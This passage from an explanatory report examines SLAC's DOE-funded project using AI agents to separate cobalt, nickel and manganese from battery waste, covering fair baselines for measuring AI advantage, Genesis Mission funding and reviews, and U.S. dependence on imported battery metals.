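But if the later refining uses conventional solvent extraction, the plant may still need much of the acid and base that SLAC hopes to save. An 80 percent product helps a recycler only if the new step and the refining together cost less, or create less waste, than the existing process.

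### What does DOE mean by AI advantage?

DOE requires Phase I teams to measure whether AI helps. According to the Department of Energy, they must provide a quantitative assessment of whether their approach is on course to produce a "transformative" scientific capability or approach to an energy application. The funding call, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), accepts several kinds of success:

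- better predictions or more scientific insight from well-prepared data
- a closer link between data and the experiments that test hypotheses
- new models, with an analysis of how much they speed up discovery
- measures of how performance improves with more data or computing power
- better or faster experiments, for example through automation or settings chosen with AI
- other measures that the team proposes

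None of these requires a particular purity, and some do not require a comparison with research done without AI. For example, a team could show that its agents predict results more accurately as they receive more data, even if a chemist still predicts them better.

DOE sets no minimum gain either. It asked applicants to propose their own measures for the review that determines whether a project may seek more money, and suggested about half a page for them. SLAC has not published its measures, which would show what the team promised before it had any results.

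One of the call's research areas, "Connections for Isolation", covers AI models that identify "chemical drivers" that significantly improve the separation of critical minerals from mixtures. SLAC's project title also uses the phrase "chemical drivers", which likely comes from the call, so the team probably applied under this heading.

Basic Energy Sciences, the Department of Energy (DOE) program that runs this area, supports fundamental research. In DOE's *Informational Webinar* (2026), the program says it wants proposals that identify an AI advantage and a viable way to achieve it. For applied projects, DOE also has reviewers ask about scaling up, realistic testing and commercial use. If SLAC's proposal counted as fundamental research, the modest purity target makes more sense.

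### Comparing recipes and comparing searches

SLAC's two planned comparisons, with conventional recovery methods and with a conventional literature search, answer different questions.

Comparing the agents' recipe with other recovery methods tests the recipe rather than the agents. For example, if the agents propose a new extractant, chemists can measure whether it separates cobalt from nickel better than Cyanex 272.

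The comparison with a literature search tests the agents, so it is closer to what DOE means by AI advantage. But it will be unfair to the conventional team if they only read papers, because the agents can learn from laboratory results.

A fair expert baseline would be a chemist experienced in metal separation who has the same papers, chemistry software, laboratory results and number of rounds as the agents. The chemist must not see the agents' proposals. Without this baseline, SLAC could credit the agents with finding something that any specialist already knows.

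A fair comparison also needs to test the agents against a standard statistical design, such as the orthogonal array in the EDTA study. This would show how many more experiments the agents save than systematic planning does. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, without a language model, would be a stronger test.

### How a weak baseline inflates the gain

Suppose the agents need 20 experiments to find a recipe that recovers cobalt with 80 percent purity and 90 percent yield. The possible settings form a grid of 900 combinations, and nine of them would meet the goal. The apparent gain depends on the comparison, as these invented figures show:

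| Comparison | Experiments needed | Apparent gain from the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Test every combination | 900 | 45 times fewer |
| Test in random order until one works | About 90 on average | 4.5 times fewer |
| Expert chemist | 40 | 2 times fewer |
| Standard statistical design | 25 | 1.25 times fewer |

The agents' performance is the same in every row. The first comparison is the most misleading, because a search can stop as soon as it finds a combination that works.

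The last figure is the fairest because it compares the agents with the best available alternative. Saving 5 experiments out of 25 could still be worthwhile, but it is much less impressive than saving 880 out of 900.

### The same feedstock and number of experiments

Both sides must start with the same feedstock. If the agents work with clean NMC111 powder and the conventional result comes from black mass, the agents may look better only because their task was easier. SLAC therefore cannot simply take its conventional figures from published papers. It would be safer to dissolve one large batch of battery material and divide the solution between the two sides.

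Both methods must also get the same number of experiments, because more attempts give more chances of a lucky result. Suppose two equally good methods each propose recipes with an average purity of 70 percent and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of 20 recipes will average about 79 percent purity, and the best of 80 about 82 percent. The method with 80 attempts would typically meet SLAC's target, and the one with 20 would narrowly miss it.

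A fair comparison also needs equal budgets. Otherwise, one side could run the same number of experiments as the other but have better instruments, more staff or more expensive reagents. The budget should include the time SLAC's chemists spend choosing among the agents' proposals, since that is skilled work.

### Repeats

Repeating the best recipes shows whether a difference between them is real. Suppose a recipe's measured purity varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If two recipes are equally good and the team runs each once, their results will differ by more than 5 points over a third of the time. If the team runs each recipe eight times and compares the averages, a gap that large will appear only about 1 percent of the time.

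The search for a recipe needs to be repeated, as well as the tests of the recipes. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and one chemist may have a better first idea than another. A contest between one run of the agents and one chemist is therefore weak evidence of which approach is usually faster.

The team should also choose its measure of success in advance, because with three metals and several possible measures, at least one comparison could easily favor the agents by chance. SLAC could include some of this planning in the data management plan that the Department of Energy requires, which must cover how others can validate and replicate the results.

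### A feedstock the agents have not seen

A recipe can work well on one solution because the agents have adjusted every setting to suit it. Testing on a new feedstock helps the team tell whether the method works more generally.

The team can run such a test with the old recipe unchanged to see whether it still works. It can also have the agents and the chemist search again to see whether the agents adapt faster than the chemist. The second test matters more for SLAC's purpose, since recyclers will always receive different mixtures.

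A new feedstock also makes it harder for a language model to succeed by recalling a published answer, and SLAC could not present a recalled answer as a discovery.

### Reagents, waste and computing

A method can achieve high purity by using more chemicals or throwing away more metal. In this invented example, both recipes start with a kilogram of NMC811:

| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Cobalt purity | 90% | 80% |
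| Cobalt yield | 30% | 90% |
| Sulfuric acid used | 6 kg | 2 kg |
| Acid per kilogram of cobalt recovered | About 330 kg | About 37 kg |

Recipe A gives a purer product but uses nine times as much acid for each kilogram of cobalt. If the plant neutralizes all the acid with sodium hydroxide, Recipe A also produces about 8.7 kilograms of sodium sulfate, compared with 2.9 for Recipe B. Reporting yield, reagent use and waste together would show these drawbacks.

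Computing also costs money. If the agents saved five experiments at $200 each but used $3,000 of language-model time and chemical calculations, the search would cost $2,000 more, though it might still be worthwhile if it finished weeks earlier. The cost of building the agents should be counted separately, because later projects could reuse them.

The project's budget may not show the full computing cost. The Department of Energy allocates time on its computers separately from the awards. The department says companies and other members of the Genesis Mission Consortium also intend to contribute computing power and language-model use. SLAC would need to record all the computing power and language-model use the agents consume, even when someone else pays for it.

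DOE's call already suggests several of these measures for projects on biological manufacturing. Its examples include product yield, variation between batches, adaptability to new conditions, and the computing resources needed to train and run the models. DOE does not list them for SLAC's likely research area, but the team could still use them.

### Can a nine-month project do all this?

A basic version of a fair comparison looks possible. The agents, an expert and a statistical design could each get 20 experiments, and the team could then run each one's best recipe eight more times. That takes 84 experiments for one feedstock and 168 for two. SLAC would run only 80 in four cycles of 20, about half as many as the two-feedstock version needs, but a robot like PNNL's could fit all 168 on two 96-well plates if the chemistry works in such small volumes.

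Repeating the searches would require many more experiments, but the team could simulate many of them on a computer. The team could test a full plate of 96 conditions once and store the results. Each method would then choose conditions one at a time and receive the stored result for each. The team could repeat this hundreds of times and compare how many choices each method typically needs.

This would test only how well the agents choose among known conditions. SLAC's chemists would still have to run new experiments to see whether the agents can find a useful reagent that was not on the plate.

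## Who pays for the project, and what happens after nine months?

If award negotiations succeed, DOE will pay for the project with a Phase I award of $500,000 to $750,000. Neither DOE nor SLAC has published the exact amount or confirmed that the award is final. To continue after nine months, the team would have to pass a DOE review, bring in a company as a partner and win one of a small number of much larger three-year awards.

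### From executive order to funding call

President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by signing Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation* (2026). In December, DOE made the first large investment, putting more than $320 million into the mission's AI capabilities, and began building its shared platform. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) reports that part of that money came from the 2025 tax law that the administration calls the Working Families Tax Cut.

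In February 2026, DOE named 26 problems for the mission to tackle and set numerical goals for some of them. For example, it promised power-grid decisions up to 20 to 100 times faster (*Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges*, 2026). DOE later described aims for critical minerals, such as less reliance on foreign suppliers, but attached no figures to them.

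The Department of Energy issued its funding call on 17 March, with $293.76 million for awards across 21 topics. The topics included critical minerals, nuclear power, biotechnology and microelectronics.

### A short and changing application period

Teams had six weeks to apply, during which DOE changed the rules three times. On 10 April it closed 12 focus areas to applications for the larger awards that year. On 17 April, 11 days before the deadline, it urged teams to file a single application under a lead institution, after previously encouraging each institution to file its own linked application. Three days later it moved the deadline from 28 April to 1 May.

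The Department of Energy told applicants who asked that it would not penalize teams for keeping to the old format. It also told them that it was handling an unusually large number of applications and had changed some of its normal procedures. In an April webinar, it warned that it might not answer every email.

### Selected, but not yet paid

The Department of Energy (DOE) announced the 278 selected projects on 22 July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations 4. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) describes the response as the largest to any funding opportunity in the department's history. DOE did not give the number of applicant teams in that release, so it is unclear how competitive the selection was.

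The project's selection only started negotiations over the award. The Department of Energy can cancel those negotiations for any reason, a warning it repeated in its August summary of projects from its biological and environmental program.

The amount of SLAC's award is also not public. The list of selections that the Department of Energy (2026) posted in July includes the lead researcher, title and institution, but not the award amount. Anderson gives no figure either, so the only available estimate is the range that DOE set for all Phase I teams.

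That range covers salaries, chemicals, equipment and overhead for the team at both institutions. Over nine months, it comes to about $56,000 to $83,000 a month.

DOE pays its own laboratories through its internal Field Work Proposal system, so SLAC does not need the kind of agreement that a university or company would sign. USC could receive its share through a subcontract from SLAC or through a separate agreement with DOE. DOE prefers the separate agreement.

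### What else the team receives

Phase I teams also get access to the Genesis Mission's platform, which includes software for building AI agents, models from industry partners and time on powerful computers.

Companies and other outside organizations cover some of the platform's cost. In July, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, which includes 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organizations as well as DOE's laboratories. The commitments include computing credits, AI models, expertise and direct funding. DOE did not say how much of this would go to Phase I teams.

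In return, DOE expects teams to put their data and models on the platform when practical, with descriptions that let other authorized researchers find and reuse them. The shared data could be useful even if SLAC's agents find no good recipe, because records of failed separations are hard to find in published papers and would help other teams avoid repeating them.

### No company named so far

A Phase I team needs partners from at least two of three groups:

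- DOE national laboratories and scientific user facilities
- companies
- universities, nonprofits and other organizations

SLAC and USC meet this requirement without a company, and Anderson doesn't mention one. A company could have taken part without receiving any of the award, since DOE counts unfunded partners as long as they contribute ideas to the research. DOE counted 157 participating companies across the 278 projects.

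The research could be harder without a recycler, which could supply industrial black mass and explain the cost and chemical use of its present process. Without one, the team may find it easier to work with purchased cathode powder.

### Which part of the call does the project answer?

DOE split the critical-minerals topic into seven focus areas, A to G, and each Phase I team had to choose one. The project's title shares the phrase "chemical drivers" with focus area 3F, "Connections for Isolation", which suggests that SLAC's team chose that area.

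Other details of the project also fit 3F. DOE asks 3F teams to separate critical minerals from "heterogeneous mixtures", and the title of SLAC's project refers to "complex battery waste". DOE also wants teams to use knowledge of materials at every scale, starting with quantum properties, and coinvestigator Frank Abild-Pedersen has long worked with quantum-chemical calculations.

The main alternative is focus area 3D, "Extraction and Processing Technologies", which explicitly includes recycling. DOE's list of selections does not give focus areas, so the match with 3F is an inference.

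The difference matters because separate parts of DOE run the two areas. Basic Energy Sciences, which funds fundamental research, runs 3F. Two offices for mining, materials and manufacturing run 3D, and DOE describes 3D's goal as complete domestic supply chains. A 3F team can more easily justify spending nine months studying why a separation works, while a 3D team would presumably have to show sooner that industry could use it.

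### Other Genesis projects on critical minerals

Several other projects are closely related to SLAC's. One of them, HARVEST-CMM, led by the chemist Justin Wilson at the University of California, Santa Barbara, also deals with metals that are hard to tell apart, such as nickel and cobalt. UC Santa Barbara describes a two-step method. A chelator, a small molecule that captures metal ions, first picks up the metal. A protein that the researchers design with AI then checks again whether it is the right one.

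Two steps can be much more selective than one. Suppose each step favors cobalt over nickel and manganese by a factor of 6. If the steps work independently, the combined factor is 36, which is the selectivity needed to recover cobalt from NMC811 at 80 percent purity.

The Santa Barbara team also predicts that its AI approach will shrink the number of options to test by at least a factor of ten and cut design cycles from months to weeks. SLAC has published a purity target but no comparable figure for its search, even though its researchers describe fewer experiments as the main benefit. The value of Santa Barbara's predictions will depend on what the team compares its approach with.

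Other July selections address related problems:

- The California Institute of Technology leads "AI-Enabled Electrochemical Refinery".
- The Massachusetts Institute of Technology leads a search for electrochemical ways to separate rare earths.
- Riven Corporation, a company in New York, leads a project on the chemistry of rare-earth separation.

DOE's biological and environmental program lists 11 more critical-mineral projects. Eight mainly concern finding minerals or extracting them from the ground or from unconventional sources. The other three, including HARVEST-CMM, use proteins to bind metals.

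SLAC also belongs to a larger effort called CM2US, in which twelve national laboratories apply AI to the whole critical minerals supply chain, from mining to manufacturing. CM2US researchers are building a digital map of that chain to show which technologies look most promising. In Ames National Laboratory's *AI-Powered National Lab collaboration launches to secure U.S. critical minerals supply*, project co-lead Ihor Hlova says automation will let the team run hundreds of experiments in days instead of years. SLAC's battery team could test many more of its agents' proposals if it had access to the automated equipment, but SLAC has not announced a plan to use it.

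Many of these projects concern rare earths, which fits DOE's priorities. The SCAC Genesis Mission Subcommittee (2026) lists three concrete DOE targets for the mission, one of which is to make more permanent magnets in the United States and secure the minerals they need. The most common strong magnets depend on rare earths. Some magnets contain cobalt, so a better way to separate it could also help meet that target, but nickel and manganese are less central to it.

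All of this is research. DOE pays for factories through other programs. For example, EnergyTech's *DOE Awards $500M to 7 Critical Mineral Projects* describes a $500 million round for seven processing, battery manufacturing and recycling projects.

### The six-month review

DOE will hold a "go/no-go" review of each Phase I project to decide whether the team is eligible for a Phase II award. The review will take place no earlier than six months after the Phase I award begins, and a team can ask to postpone it by up to three months to finish planned work such as experiments.

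DOE told applicants to budget for a project running from 1 July 2026 to 31 March 2027, but it did not announce the selections until 22 July. If SLAC's award began that day, the earliest review would be in late January 2027. With the longest extension, the review would be in late April, about when the nine months end.

If the team runs four cycles of about ten weeks each, it will be partway through the third after six months. The extension to nine months would let it nearly finish the fourth. A chemist who needs to repeat the best recipes, or try them on a second feedstock, would have good reason to ask for the extra time.

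### A deadline before the review

The deadline for this year's Phase I teams to apply for Phase II is 17 December 2026, before any of their reviews can take place. Even a project that started on DOE's planned date of 1 July would not reach six months until January.

The Department of Energy kept the December date through all three changes to the call. Its page on the call listed the date after the last change, and its entry on the federal grants website still showed it in late August.

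The dates may fit together because the call lets the leader of a Phase I project submit a Phase II proposal as part of the go/no-go process. DOE may want the application before it decides who is eligible. Teams would then have to describe a three-year project before they know how the nine-month one turned out. SLAC's team would have worked for less than five months when it applied, enough time for two ten-week cycles if it started on 22 July and fewer if it started later.

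The team could still apply after the deadline because the call stays open, but DOE can decline late applications without reviewing them. DOE also plans to amend the call or issue a new one in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, and to hold a second competition for awards of both sizes. SLAC has not said whether it will apply.

### What a Phase II award would involve

| | Phase I | Phase II |
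|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 months | 3 years |
| Total award | $500,000 to $750,000 | About $6 million to $15 million |
| Required partners | At least two of the three groups | At least one national laboratory and one company |
| Purpose | Demonstrate an AI workflow and measure whether it helps | Develop the most promising approaches with a larger team |

DOE based the Phase II range on yearly spending. A $500,000 award over nine months is equivalent to about $667,000 a year, and three years at three times that rate comes to $6 million. A $750,000 award over nine months is equivalent to $1 million a year, and three years at five times that rate comes to $15 million. DOE allows larger and smaller budgets where they make sense. One of the July selections, a three-year nuclear energy project, is worth $60 million.

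SLAC and USC could not apply for Phase II on their own, because a Phase II team must include a company. They could add a battery recycler or a chemical manufacturer. DOE also allows Phase I teams to merge, drop members and take on additional focus areas. Merging with a group that designs metal-binding molecules, for example, could give SLAC's agents new extractants to test.

DOE required this year's direct applicants for Phase II to include early results showing that AI had sped up or improved their research. If it asks the same of teams coming from Phase I, SLAC will need its comparison with conventional methods, as well as samples that meet the 80 percent purity target, to win Phase II funding.

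### How many teams will advance?

DOE says only a "small fraction" of Phase I teams will win Phase II awards. It has not given a number, but its October awards offer a rough guide. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million in total, or about $13 million each. It also reports six additional Phase I projects and puts the first year's total at 297.

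If DOE made 12 such awards to Phase I teams next year, about one team in 25 would advance. More could advance if teams merged or DOE made smaller awards. New applicants might also compete for the same money.

SLAC's team would be aiming for a project like AXIS, one of the October projects. AXIS, led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, will use AI to design more efficient electrochemical ways to extract rare earths from domestic sources. Illinois researchers had already separated cobalt from nickel with an electric current. If AXIS received an average award, it has about 18 to 27 times as much money as SLAC's project and four times as long to spend it.

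Funding is the main uncertainty. Even if every Phase I team received the minimum, the awards announced in July and October would total about $360 million, including the $60 million nuclear project. DOE set aside only $293.76 million for the call. It can pay for three-year projects in stages, so it has not necessarily overspent, but some of the later payments may have to come from future budgets, which would leave less for new Phase II awards.

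SLAC's team could do everything DOE asks and still receive no more funding. DOE has told applicants that funding in later years depends on Congress. It also said that every Phase I team would get a review, even if its focus area was closed to Phase II applications in 2026, but that passing would not guarantee that money was available in that area. DOE had not yet decided which areas to include in 2027.

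A Phase I project ends if it does not win a Phase II award. SLAC and USC could look for money elsewhere, and other researchers could reuse whatever data and software the team had placed on DOE's platform.

### Where the project stands

Neither SLAC nor USC had published a status report by early December 2026. The best sign of activity comes from GovCIO Media & Research, which describes SLAC's researchers as already using AI agents to look for ways to recover the metals. Maniyanganam speaks of the laboratory experiments as still to come, so the literature search may have begun before them. The interview does not mention any recipe that the agents have proposed.

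## How far does the United States depend on imported cobalt, nickel and manganese?

The United States relies on imports for all of its manganese, about four-fifths of its cobalt and two-fifths of its nickel. Most of the imported cobalt and newly mined nickel comes from friendly countries such as Norway and Canada. The greater risk is elsewhere in the supply chain, where a few countries dominate production. The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) mines most of the world's cobalt, and Indonesia mines most of the nickel. China refines most of the cobalt and makes almost all the battery-grade manganese sulfate.

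### U.S. consumption and imports

The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) publishes yearly estimates for each metal. The 2025 figures below, in metric tons, come from Ewing's *Cobalt* (2026), Stewart's *Nickel* (2026) and Kim's *Manganese* (2026).

| | Cobalt | Nickel | Manganese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 9,600 | 220,000 | 640,000 |
| Mine output | 300 | 10,000 | None |
| Output from scrap | 2,000 | 130,000 | Negligible |
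| Net import reliance | 79% | 41% | 100% |
| Main suppliers, 2021–24 | Norway 26%, Finland 16%, Canada 14%, Japan 14% | Canada 44%, Norway 11%, Australia 8%, Brazil 7% (excluding scrap) | Gabon 23%, South Africa 21%, Malaysia 11%, Australia 10% |

Net import reliance is imports minus exports, adjusted for changes in stocks, as a share of consumption. In 2025 the United States imported about 100,000 tons of primary nickel (nickel from ore rather than scrap) and exported 9,800, which leaves net imports of roughly 90,000 tons. Manufacturers also used 130,000 tons of nickel from scrap, so total consumption was 220,000 tons. Dividing 90,000 by 220,000 gives a net import reliance of 41 percent.

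Without scrap, reliance on imported nickel would be nearly 100 percent. Most of the scrap is stainless steel, and most of the recycled nickel goes into new steel and other alloys. The 41 percent figure therefore understates the supply risk for companies that need nickel for batteries.

The cobalt figure is less certain. It rose from 74 percent in 2024 to 79 percent in 2025, but Ewing's preliminary numbers for trade, scrap and stocks would put the 2025 figure at about 82 percent.

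Domestic mining does little to reduce U.S. dependence on imports. The Eagle Mine in Michigan produces nickel and cobalt, but its owner sends the concentrated ore to Canada or overseas for processing. The last U.S. refinery for primary nickel closed in 1985. No U.S. mine has produced ore containing at least 20 percent manganese since 1970.

The United States uses cobalt, nickel and manganese mainly in steel and other alloys, not batteries. About half of the cobalt goes into superalloys, mostly for jet engines. Steel and other alloys take more than 85 percent of the nickel, and most manganese is used in steelmaking. Ewing's list of suppliers covers cobalt metal, oxides and salts, so it doesn't show where the cobalt inside imported batteries comes from.

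### Who mines, refines and makes battery chemicals?

The DRC mined 73 percent of the world's cobalt in 2025 and Indonesia 14 percent, according to *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026) by the Cobalt Institute, an industry association. China refined 79 percent, far ahead of Finland at 7 percent. Chinese companies are also important in mining. One of them, CMOC, operates the DRC's two largest cobalt mines and produces almost 40 percent of the world's supply.

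China also relies on the DRC for cobalt. According to the column *Congo's cobalt curbs expose China's critical metals weak spot*, China mines little cobalt itself, so its refineries depend on imported material.

Indonesia mined about two-thirds of the world's nickel in 2025, by Stewart's figures. It is also the largest refiner and accounts for almost all recent growth in refined nickel, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). Stainless Steel World's *The world nickel market in 2025 and 2026* attributes much of Indonesia's mining growth to Chinese-backed projects. In *Outlook for key minerals*, the IEA expects the top three mining countries to supply 85 percent of nickel by 2035, up from 75 percent in 2024. China makes most of the nickel sulfate used in batteries.

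Manganese mining is more spread out. South Africa produced 38 percent of the world total in 2025, Gabon 25 percent and Ghana 10 percent. The bottleneck is refining the ore into high-purity manganese sulfate, the salt used to make cathodes. China made 95 percent of it in 2024, plants in Belgium and Japan made the rest, and the United States made none, according to *Manganese for Electric Vehicle Batteries* (Guberman, 2025).

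A list of direct suppliers can hide these bottlenecks. Norway, Finland and Japan together supply more than half of U.S. cobalt imports, but none is on Ewing's list of leading cobalt miners. In *Indirect mineral import reliance and provenance*, a study listed by the USGS, Brainard, Gulley and Nassar note that countries often export more of a mineral than they produce, which suggests they are only intermediaries. A refinery in a friendly country is a weaker safeguard if its raw material comes from the DRC.

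New projects may not correct the imbalance. The IEA finds that companies outside the dominant countries are planning far more mining than refining. SLAC's project addresses metal separation, which is a large part of refining.

### The DRC's cobalt bans and quotas

The DRC banned cobalt exports on 22 February 2025. Oversupply had pushed the price of cobalt hydroxide, the country's main cobalt export, down to $5.60 a pound, at or below the cost of production. In October the government replaced the ban with quotas that allow exports of up to 96,600 tons a year in 2026 and 2027, less than half of what the country mines.

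The Cobalt Institute reports that during 2025 the price of cobalt hydroxide rose by more than 300 percent, cobalt sulfate by 266 percent and cobalt metal by 130 percent. The average U.S. price of cobalt metal rose by only about 25 percent, to $21 a pound, but that average includes the weeks of low prices at the start of the year.

American buyers did not run short of cobalt in 2025. U.S. imports rose by 30 percent that year, and industry stocks grew by more than half. Ewing thinks uncertainty about the ban probably contributed to both increases. Chinese refiners had a harder time because shipments from the DRC almost stopped in the last quarter.

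The quotas kept supply tight in 2026. The DRC exported 41,100 tons of cobalt in the first half of the year, 59 percent less than in the same period of 2024, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026). Almost half of the second quarter's shipments left in June. Exporters had until the end of that month to use their export rights before any unused ones passed to a state-controlled entity, according to Mining Weekly's *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026).

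Congo's government also banned exports of cobalt concentrate, which is partly processed ore, in an order dated 29 June (Mining Weekly's *Congo bans exports of copper, cobalt concentrates, official order says* (2026)). It wants more processing done at home. The ban will probably have little immediate effect on supply, since most of the country's cobalt is already exported as hydroxide.

On 30 November 2026 the DRC suspended cobalt exports again, this time with no end date. Its regulator cited persistently falling prices, weaker consumption and rising inventories, according to Voltgrid News' *Congo Cobalt Export Suspension Starts Nov. 30; AP Cites 75% of Supply* (2026). It is too early to measure the effect. Cargo usually takes about two months to reach China, so refiners there should keep receiving earlier shipments until about the end of January.

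Both bans were attempts to raise prices in an oversupplied market, and neither singled out the United States. MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026) gives the same reason for the second ban. Such measures can still cause a shortage later. In *Outlook* (2026), the IEA projects that cobalt supply in 2035 will fall more than 25 percent short of what the market needs, compared with just over 15 percent in its projection before the quotas.

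### Nickel, manganese and tariffs

Nickel, by contrast, was in global surplus every year from 2022 to 2025, and its average price fell by another 11 percent in 2025. Low prices led several Australian companies to suspend mining, and the country's output fell by more than half. A low-cost supplier can therefore increase other countries' dependence without restricting exports.

Indonesia used a 2020 ban on nickel ore exports to build its industry, encouraging companies to build refineries there. Many of those plants now depend on imported sulfur, which they use to make sulfuric acid. The Cobalt Institute reports that the price of sulfur delivered to Indonesia rose from $182 to $483 a ton in 2025, and that the plants need about 11.4 tons of it for each ton of nickel. The increase would add about $3,400 to the cost of a ton of nickel, nearly a quarter of nickel's average price that year.

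Sulfur supplies became even less secure in 2026, when conflict in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz. China responded by restricting sulfuric acid exports in May, according to the IEA, and acid prices surged. Higher acid prices also affect battery recyclers.

In October 2025 China announced export controls further along the battery supply chain, on cathode materials, their precursors, and battery-making equipment and technology. Before the controls took effect, it suspended them for a year.

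Low prices have affected U.S. manganese imports more than export restrictions have. According to S&P Global, U.S. imports of manganese ore fell by 47.7 percent between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, and the mining company Eramet attributed the fall largely to weak prices. But Gabon, which supplies 64 percent of U.S. manganese ore imports, announced in 2025 that it would ban ore exports from 2029.

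Standard U.S. tariffs on these metals are mostly low. At the end of 2025, unalloyed nickel, manganese ore and most unwrought cobalt entered duty-free, and cobalt sulfate faced a 1.4 percent duty. Imports from particular countries can face additional duties.

Manganese metal is the exception, with a standard tariff of 14 percent. China still supplied 69 percent of U.S. imports of manganese metal and related products by value from 2022 to 2024. South Africa supplied 22 percent, even though its metal could enter duty-free. Guberman calculates that the Chinese products cost about 34 percent less per unit, and reports that South African producers pay more for labor and energy and face stricter environmental rules.

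### How strong is the security argument?

DOE argues that dependence on foreign suppliers of critical minerals threatens national security and the economy.

The argument that cobalt is a security concern rests mainly on its use in jet engines, not batteries. Ewing says nickel-based alloys and ceramics could possibly replace cobalt in engines, but warns that this can reduce performance or raise costs. The Cobalt Institute estimates military demand at only 6,800 tons a year worldwide, about 2.5 percent of all cobalt use. A government could secure enough cobalt for military use without replacing all of its country's imports.

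For the wider economy, a price increase matters less than a physical shortage. Critical minerals make up about a quarter of the cost of a battery cell but only about 3 percent of the price of an average electric car, according to the IEA's *Policy pathways* (2026). If the prices of battery minerals tripled, the price of an electric car would rise by about 5 percent.

A shortage can stop production. After China restricted exports of several rare earths in April 2025, some carmakers had to cut output or temporarily close factories. The DRC's first cobalt ban did not do comparable damage in the United States, where buyers paid more but also imported more. The second ban could do more damage if it outlasts buyers' stocks.

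### Allies, stockpiles and new mines

According to the Cobalt Institute, refiners in Finland, Canada, Japan and Norway produced about 30,000 tons of cobalt in 2025. That is roughly three times U.S. consumption, although these refiners have other customers and some need imported raw material. The United States and the DRC have also announced plans for a strategic partnership, which could improve American access to the DRC's cobalt.

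A stockpile can provide cobalt sooner than a new mine. In 2025 the U.S. government asked for offers to sell it 7,480 tons of cobalt over five years, but canceled the request later that year. That amount would have covered about nine months of U.S. consumption and cost about $350 million at the 2025 average price.

The IEA estimates that countries other than the dominant supplier could stockpile 11 high-risk materials for less than $900 million a year in total. But a stockpile helps only until it runs out, and only if the metal in it is usable. DOE holds about 9,700 tons of radioactively contaminated nickel in Paducah, Kentucky.

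New mines could last longer, but the United States has limited ore that is profitable to extract. Its cobalt reserves of 70,000 tons equal about seven years of consumption, and its manganese deposits are very low grade. Companies are considering or developing nickel mines in five states. Since an executive order in April 2025, several have also applied to explore the seabed.

Without domestic refineries, new mines could export more concentrate, as the Eagle Mine does. Three companies are considering or developing nickel refineries in Missouri, Oklahoma and Texas. Guberman also describes plans for two plants that would make battery-grade manganese sulfate, with 65,000 tons a year from one in Louisiana and 60,000 from one in Arizona. Both projects have received federal grants.

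### Using less cobalt and nickel

Battery makers can avoid cobalt and nickel by using LFP cathodes, which are used in most electric-car batteries in China. The IEA says the rapid spread of LFP has slowed the expected growth in cobalt demand. But LFP batteries store less energy for their weight, so cars that use them usually have a shorter range.

Adding manganese to LFP can improve its performance. Guberman reports that Tesla and other carmakers are exploring this option, along with other high-manganese batteries. China refines 79 percent of cobalt and makes 95 percent of manganese sulfate, so a carmaker that switched from NMC would stop using the first but need more of the second. The switch would save money on metals but might not make the carmaker's supply more secure. It also would not reduce the need for cobalt in jet engines.

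### Is domestic production worth the extra cost?

The economic case for domestic production is that private companies may not buy enough protection against supply disruptions. A battery maker that chooses the cheapest cobalt saves money every year, but if supplies stop, its customers and workers share the losses. The IEA calls the extra cost of more varied supply a "mineral security premium" and compares it to insurance. It suggests that governments, industry and consumers could share it.

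The argument against building domestic supply is that it may be an expensive way to insure against shortages, and that allies or stockpiles might provide the same protection for less. The IEA finds that refineries outside the dominant countries cost 20 percent to more than 150 percent more to build and about 50 percent more to run. Prices could also collapse after the refineries open, as happened to nickel mines in Australia.

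For a typical rare-earth refinery outside the leading country, the IEA calculates that supporting the product's price would raise the project's annual rate of return by 2.4 percentage points and cost the government about $18 million a year. Grants toward construction would raise the return by 1.3 points and cost $3.5 million a year. Grants therefore cost less than half as much per point of return, but they don't protect the owner if prices fall later.

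Better separation could lower a refinery's running costs, but the IEA attributes the higher running costs mainly to raw materials and energy. Even a very good separation recipe from SLAC's agents would close only part of the cost gap, unless it also saved energy or worked with cheaper black mass.

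## How much could spent batteries supply, and would better separation change that?

In 2030, retired electric-car batteries could supply from 3 percent to about half of the cobalt the United States uses today, but at most about 6 percent of the nickel and less than 1 percent of the manganese. Better separation alone would add little to those totals, because good plants already recover most of the metal that reaches them. A bigger problem is that many batteries and much black mass never reach an American refinery. The stronger case for SLAC's research is that cheaper separation could make more refineries worth building.

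### The metal in one battery

Anderson's figure of tens of pounds of valuable metals per car battery is easy to check, because Iyer and Kelly (2023), in *Updates to Lithium-Ion Battery Material Composition for Vehicles*, list the materials in typical packs as modeled at Argonne National Laboratory. For a car with a 300-mile range, an 84-kilowatt-hour pack and an NMC622 cathode, the calculation has three steps:

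1. The pack stores 186.1 watt-hours per kilogram, so it weighs 84,000 ÷ 186.1, or 451 kilograms.
2. Cathode powder makes up 26.55 percent of that weight, or 120 kilograms.
3. By atomic weight, the powder is 36.3 percent nickel, 12.2 percent cobalt and 11.3 percent manganese.

The same steps give the metal in packs of equal capacity with other cathodes:

| Cathode | Pack weight | Nickel | Manganese | Cobalt | All three |
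|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMC111 | 475 kg | 27.0 kg | 25.3 kg | 27.1 kg | 79.4 kg (175 lb) |
| NMC622 | 451 kg | 43.5 kg | 13.6 kg | 14.6 kg | 71.7 kg (158 lb) |
| NMC811 | 428 kg | 51.7 kg | 6.0 kg | 6.5 kg | 64.2 kg (141 lb) |
| NCA | 438 kg | 55.5 kg | 0 | 10.4 kg | 65.9 kg (145 lb) |
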